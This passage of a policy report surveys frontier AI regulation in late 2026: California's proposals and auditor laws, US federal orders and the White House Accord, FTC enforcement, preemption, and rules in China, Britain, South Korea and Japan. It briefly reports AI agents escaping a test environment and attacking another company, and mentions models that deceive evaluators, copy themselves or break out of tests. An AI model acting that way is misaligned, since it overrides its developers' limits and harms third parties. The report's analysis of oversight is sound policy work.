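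Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against the milder bill too, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it (The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025)). Collin McCune, who handles government affairs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, liked some of its provisions but thought the biggest danger was the precedent it set for states, rather than Congress, to lead on AI. New York and Illinois had similar laws within a year.

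### What California may add

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. He released their recommendations on 18 November.

The recommendations would have the state, not each developer, set baseline standards and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed private auditors, for which SB 813 already provides a framework, would do the testing and give the state their unredacted findings. Developers would have to report more kinds of critical incidents, and do so within 48 hours. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

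The state could also order a developer to halt a model if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The proposal protects developers more than the federal FRONTIER Act, under which a company might wait up to 45 days for a judge. The proposal also lets officials act on a risk of losing control without first predicting deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

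The most ambitious proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. California has unusual influence here because it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, by the governor's office's 2025 count. But a company might respond to a cap by moving the research elsewhere. Officials would also have to distinguish a model that designs its successor from one that helps engineers write code. The proposed disclosure of computing used to automate AI development would help, but officials would still have to decide where to draw the line.

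None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's term ends in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

### The June order on federal reviews

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to require government clearance before the release of certain models, a stricter rule than any state had adopted. Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines (The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

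The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It told agencies to set up a voluntary process within 60 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can fix weaknesses early.

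An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days could be useful for finding and fixing flaws. But the NSA tests only cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangerous skill was in biology would not qualify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements.

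*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government met the leading companies in early August to discuss the review framework but kept it private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge what the companies agreed to or how free a developer feels to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic had to suspend two models under export controls, a separate and compulsory power.

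### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both signed the EU's code of practice, are not among the signatories. The commitments fit on one page and consist of four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
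2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would avoid much of this problem, because companies could follow the same rule without agreeing on it with competitors. The Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over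 time.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It held its first meeting in late October and is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The statement gave no date for finishing an audit or publishing the results.

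A signatory that does nothing by these dates breaks no law, though it might face bad publicity or lose favour with the White House. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Falsely claiming to have hired an auditor could count as deception under consumer law, and SB 53 forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that wrote the Accord's controls into its California framework would have to carry them out under California law.

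Voluntary commitments can also weaken when the president changes. President Joe Biden obtained safety pledges from AI companies in 2023, including promises of internal and external security testing. Before Trump returned to office, journalists asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep the pledges, and only some explicitly said yes (FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

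### Enforcing existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC is enforcing a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law. Its investigators will probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to a source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

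In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and information about privacy policies (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The main victim in July was another company, and the agents reached very little customer content. Punishment may also be slow, because for a first breach of the general ban the agency can usually only obtain an order, and then seek civil penalties if the company violates it. As of 1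 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, regards AI as a tool and wants companies held liable for the harm their products cause. He said in September that if someone told a tool to do something and it did, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His example fits a criminal who uses a chatbot better than it fits the July attack, which nobody at OpenAI ordered. For that attack, the FTC would have to argue that OpenAI tested its agents carelessly or misled people about the risks. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which consults some of the companies he is investigating.

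### Should the companies police themselves?

The administration mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China and that burdensome rules would slow American companies. Trump has said he will "only encourage AI", and that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies will restrain companies if necessary. Ferguson adds that large companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Supporters of the Accord can also point out that developers understand their systems better than officials do and can change a safeguard in days, while a legislature may need a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

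Critics reply that the companies were already policing themselves when their agents escaped. Many developers had internal safety teams before the Accord, and OpenAI had also published a framework. Newsom accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies instead of protecting the public. An investigation under existing law can take longer than a company needs to build its next model. On competition, critics can point to California, which exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties. The Accord does not bind companies that did not sign it, including any that enter the market later.

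The argument about China is strongest against rules that delay releases, such as licensing, and much weaker against disclosure, because a developer can publish its framework and report an incident without holding back a model. Even AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. The administration's trust in developers' expertise is reasonable, but that trust is not a reason to make audits optional, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without knowing how to design better ones.

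### One national rule or fifty?

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Its supporters argue that a patchwork of state rules would raise costs and make American companies less competitive. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warns that displacing state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing new ones (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). California applies the same logic within its own borders, where SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

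For frontier models, the burden of complying with different state laws still looks modest. California and New York use the same thresholds, and a developer can often satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. The burden would grow if states demanded separate audits under different standards. A California shutdown order could also cut off customers in the other 49 states, who have no vote in California. But displacing the state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding rules written for frontier developers, leaving the Accord and general laws such as the one the FTC enforces.

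| Date | Federal attempt to limit state AI laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year ban on state regulation, in a budget bill | Senate rejected it 99–1 |
| November 2025 | New language to block enforcement of state laws | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In effect |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | Not enacted |
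| July 2026 | FTC draft policy statement | Proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Under revision |

After preemption failed twice in Congress, the White House and Republican leaders tried in March to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). In June a bipartisan House draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, proposed to override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The time limit would have let states return to the subject if Congress again failed to act.

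Executive Order 14365 created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", but it does not itself cancel any state law. In its draft, the FTC argues that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a state law such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to displace state law. Courts had not settled the dispute by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

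Federal pressure may change state law even without a court ruling. xAI and the Department of Justice sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had decided the cases. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The November elections made a broad federal override of state AI laws much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's revision would instead make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. That minimum is easy to apply to deadlines, since 48 hours is stricter than 72, but it is harder to say whether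 a state law that caps self-improvement without requiring audits is stricter than a federal law that requires audits without capping self-improvement.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation, and he sees this as a chance for narrower legislation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans need Democratic votes to pass a law that weakens the state rules. Unless the two parties reach a deal or a court intervenes, the state laws will probably remain the main binding rules for frontier developers in 2027.

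## What have China, Britain, South Korea and Japan chosen?

Of these four countries, only China in practice requires a company to get official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. But its officials test mainly for forbidden content. South Korea has safety duties for the most powerful models but does not yet penalise anyone for breaking them. Britain and Japan depend on developers' cooperation, although in November 2026 Japan's government outlined a bill with penalties.

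### China: approval before launch

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which regulators issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), enforces them. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

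Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register, while Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought officials were treating registration as a licence. Interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 mostly support Sheehan, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise.

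A company in China starts with an algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it usually has to register the model as well. It submits a report on its own safety tests, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords, and sets up accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but it can keep repeating this process for a long time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024, and it does not publish the number still waiting. The lawyers who described the process contradicted one another on some details and said it kept changing, so it may work differently now.

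Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the officials' main concern. The national standard behind the assessment, which took effect in November 2025, supports that expectation. It keeps the 90 percent pass mark of the 2024 version and lists 31 risks, according to a translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, twelve concern business conduct and individual rights, and two concern unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A company needs at least 50 test questions on each of the political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the others.

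The list does not include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, though an official could fit some of these under terrorism or national security. The 2024 version told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but did not explain how to do so. The draft national standard dropped that passage, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* points out.

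A test with an overall pass mark would be a poor way to find such dangers anyway. If a company put 20 questions about biological weapons into a set of 2,000, a model that gave harmful answers to all 20 and acceptable answers to the rest would still score 99 percent.

China could still use its registry and safety self-assessments for frontier risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Chinese officials already have access to models before launch, which American and British officials get only if a developer agrees. But they would need different tests, and testers who understand biology and hacking. They would also need a way to examine models that a company uses only internally, because the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public. Regulators can inspect how a provider trained its model, but no independent evaluator has a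 continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Several other binding rules in China deal with social harm or security in general. Providers must label AI-generated content. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks more closely, but it does not specify which dangerous capabilities developers should test for. Rules for services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors, need a parent's consent for users under 14, and must step in when a user seems to be at risk of suicide (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026)).

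### China's guidance on loss of control

Chinese officials take severe risks seriously but have mostly addressed them through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by the standards committee TC260, is voluntary. Its 2025 revision warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this acknowledgement significant but was unsatisfied with the remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from such models.

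Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Its advice that developers check safety during training is not legally binding.

China's rules for AI agents may become binding sooner. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. In high-risk sectors such as healthcare, the May policy provides for mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The policy also aims for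 70 percent of major industries to adopt agents by 2027 (City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*), so officials will be promoting agents while writing their safety rules.

China's closest equivalent to an American frontier threshold is in a draft export rule. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export a frontier model if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying itself.

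Companies already have to register such exports while the ministries consider the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the controls apply only to exports, so a model too dangerous to export could still be sold in China if it passed the content tests.

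China also has no general AI law. Three groups of scholars have published drafts of one. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for such a law, because a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

### Britain: the bill that never came

Britain has no law written for frontier AI. Existing regulators apply their own laws to it, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release, under voluntary agreements (International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). If the institute found a dangerous capability, ministers could ask the developer to delay release, but they have no power designed to force a delay.

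In July 2024, Britain's Labour government said it would seek a law imposing duties on the developers of the most powerful models. By March 2026 it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, a delay that Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) criticised. There was still no bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September 2026.

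The government has also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, defined as AI able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one has no government backing.

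On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the government's fullest response to the summer's incidents. He told developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control, and said Britain would "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

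Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, such as hospitals, and not to AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). That would be a serious gap, because although Hugging Face could report the attack in July, only OpenAI had the records to explain it.

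Ministers argue that regulating AI by its use leaves room for innovation, and that voluntary testing works. Narayan says Britain is the only country besides the United States that can test almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked such access for foreign testers, and that the institute had only recently resumed its work when he spoke. A British law could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it could not make an American company sell there or make the US government permit the test.

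### South Korea: duties without penalties, for now

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety requirements for frontier systems a world first, although the EU's duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. Companies can release a model without government approval, according to The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*.

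The Act places safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI, which it identifies partly by training compute. Its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about the same as California's. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They can choose most of the methods themselves.

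The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that in January the South Korean government believed no model anywhere met the criteria. That may have changed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Colville estimates was trained with about 10^26 FLOP.

Even if the Act now covers a model, the developer faces little risk of a penalty yet. The ministry promised not to investigate or penalise companies for at least a year, and it may extend this grace period beyond January 2027. After that, the ministry will order a company to correct a violation and fine the company only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in 13 seconds.

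Korean start-ups have complained loudly about the law, mainly about its vague wording and its rules for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending, where the ministry can take up to 60 days to decide whether a system is covered. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey of 101 start-ups in which 98 percent had no system in place to comply. These complaints are a weak argument against the frontier duties, which few if any start-ups would have to meet.

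### Japan: from cooperation towards orders

Japan's AI law of May 2025 is mainly meant to promote the technology. The government can investigate a provider, give it guidance and publicise problems, but cannot fine it. Separate guidelines for businesses are not binding. Under their 2026 revision, companies should keep people involved in the decisions of AI agents (The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026)). Japan therefore left developers to handle severe risks almost entirely on their own.

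This approach takes few resources and gives companies little reason to avoid Japan, but it fails when a company won't cooperate. The government has now admitted that some providers did not answer its inquiries. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* reports that a ruling-party panel had already called for penalties in April 2026, partly because of deepfakes and copyright violations.

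On 27 November a government panel outlined a reform aimed at powerful services that could cause widespread harm. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government when they detect serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents, this wording might require a developer to report a dangerous hacking ability found a week before launch.

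The government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only a company that disobeyed an order or a demand for information would face a penalty. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $627,000, but the official text gives no figure. It also doesn't specify how quickly companies must report incidents or whether officials may inspect their offices, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). The government expects to send a bill to parliament in 2027, so none of this is binding yet.

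### A dangerous model from abroad

Suppose an American company releases a model over the internet, and officials in all four countries conclude that it gives too much help to hackers.

| Country | What officials could do in December 2026 | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| China | Refuse registration and block the service | A mandatory standard for agents |
| Britain | Ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model | Incident reporting under the cyber bill |
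| South Korea | Advise the company | Orders and small fines after the grace period |
| Japan | Investigate and give guidance | Orders and fines, if parliament passes the bill |

Of the four countries, China has by far the strongest powers over who can use a model within its borders. It might not need them, because Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access in China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But blocking a model in China does not stop someone abroad from using it to attack Chinese networks. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

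South Korea and Japan both want their rules to apply to foreign companies. The Korean law requires some of them to appoint a local representative, and the Japanese reform would cover foreign services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. The fines would hardly matter to a large developer, since even Japan's 100 million yen is less than seven minutes' revenue for the company with $50 billion in annual revenue. A public order might work better, because most companies do not want to be seen defying a government in a country where they do business.

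If the developer had published the model's weights, none of the four governments could recall it. Chinese officials could still refuse to register services built on it, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could run them privately.

The American government could do more than China, Britain, South Korea or Japan about a model kept on its developer's own computers. Its export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, but foreign governments cannot count on it to use this power in their interest. After the suspension, Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI adviser to South Korea's president, warned that such controls could return at any time and cut Koreans off from models they rely on. He said the country must keep building its own models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

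## Who should check the developers: the state or private auditors?

Most rules for frontier AI depend on someone outside the company finding out what a model can do and whether the developer keeps its promises. A government can do this work itself, or leave it to private auditors and supervise them.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine auditing regimes divide the work between public and private bodies. Eight are American, and one, for large online platforms, is European. The paper counts almost any outside check as an audit, including a test of a model, and breaks each audit into three steps: choosing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence and writing the report. Different people can take each step. For example, to check a model's hacking ability, a government institute could write the practice tasks, a private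 firm could run the model on them, and officials could decide whether the score is too high.

### When the state does the checking itself

Officials tend to do more of the auditing when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks are uncertain, when the auditor has to see sensitive information, and when checking is expensive. In aviation, officials help collect the evidence, judge it and check the auditors. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and officials only check the auditors, partly because there are far too many devices for one agency to test.

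Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these four conditions and three others: how few companies dominate the market, how much public attention the industry gets, and how rare the auditors' skills are.

| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
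| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Estimates of the risk from AI vary too widely to settle whether the state or private auditors should check developers. The low estimates put AI closer to financial securities than to aviation, while the high ones make the case for state auditing stronger for AI than for nuclear power. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could therefore accept the whole comparison with these industries and still prefer private auditors.

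The paper leans towards a large role for the state. It recommends that governments take a direct part in testing the most dangerous abilities, especially when testers need to examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors would check how a company manages risk (governance audits) and how it protects its data and weights (security audits). They could also run standard tests that need only the model's answers. Officials would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and penalise bad work.

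Security audits fit this division awkwardly. An auditor who checks how a developer protects its weights learns where the protection is weak, and that information would also be useful to a foreign spy. The paper accepts that some security audits involve information that could harm the public, so a government might reasonably reserve those audits for people with security clearance.

The division of work between the state and private auditors can also change over time. Continued access let officials in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity learn enough to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take on more of the work.

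Stein and colleagues estimate that the state would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. They scaled the number of officials overseeing other industries to the American generative AI market, worth $25 billion in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough, and revenue is an odd basis for them, because doubling sales does not double the number of models officials have to test.

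A count of the testers gives a similar answer, however. The paper suggests that a demanding audit of a single threat could take up to a dozen people. For the four threats in the EU's code of practice and six developers, that makes

12 × 4 × 6 = 288 people

if all six developers needed testing at once.

The study did not test whether any of the nine regimes works. It assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risk, so it is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Aviation had one of the highest scores, yet two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

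### The public testing institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, studies safeguards and advises ministers, but has no power to regulate. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks and foreign models. That September CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack. It didn't need DeepSeek's agreement to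 test the models, because the company publishes their weights.

Both institutes need the developer's consent to test closed models, but the access they get can be deep. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had shown the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and switched off some protections for them, and that they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it describes a case in which the company and the testers wanted the same thing.

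If OpenAI had disputed the findings, neither institute could have ordered it to do anything. The testers could have gone to a minister or the Secretary of Commerce, who would have needed some other power, such as export controls, to act. They could also have published their results, but OpenAI might then have refused them access to its next model. A public institute without a legal right of access therefore faces some of the same pressure as a private auditor who hopes for another contract. The EU's AI Office has that right.

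State testers also answer to politicians. After the Trump administration's disputes with Anthropic, many people would suspect a political motive if CAISI wrote a harsh report on the company or a favorable one on a rival, even if the testers had done honest work.

### How much can a private auditor know?

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, commercial and non-profit, to do most of the checking, so that the public does not have to rely entirely on the government's expertise and speed. These auditors would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models.

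Audits differ in depth, so the paper proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) that show how much confidence a result deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, the auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and considers risks across the company. AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions untested, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Auditors get more access at each level, which can include a model's internal workings, training records, the company's allocation of computing power, minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff.

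The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's released models would have had little reason to look at the test environment from which the agents escaped in July, but an AAL-2 audit might have covered it. However, OpenAI had overlooked warning signs in its own records, so it might not have known to show them to an auditor.

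AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the model being tested is the one the company uses, that the logs are complete, and that the company is not running anything undeclared on other computers. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show cannot be sure of any of these. The paper recommends that companies, governments and philanthropists fund research and early trials.

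Even a good audit can become misleading within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automated monitoring of the model and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

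The auditors also need oversight. The paper proposes a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The new body would write auditing standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test models or products and could gain work from the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Robert Trager of Oxford signed both this paper and the one by Stein and colleagues. Both papers support private audits of governance and security under public oversight, and they differ mainly on who should test for the most dangerous abilities.

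The choice between the state and private auditors depends largely on whether a government can hire enough good testers. If it cannot, it would do better to supervise other people's tests than to run poor ones itself. But it would still need some skilled testers, because officials who have never tested a model will struggle to recognise a bad test.

### California's two auditor laws

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, one compulsory for auditors and the other voluntary.

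From 1 January 2029, the compulsory law will bar anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably count. A university group that tests a model purely for research probably would not have to register.

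A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. According to Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must cover the audit's results, its limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

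An earlier version of California's bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving from auditor to developer and from developer to auditor, but California kept it only for moves from developer to auditor.

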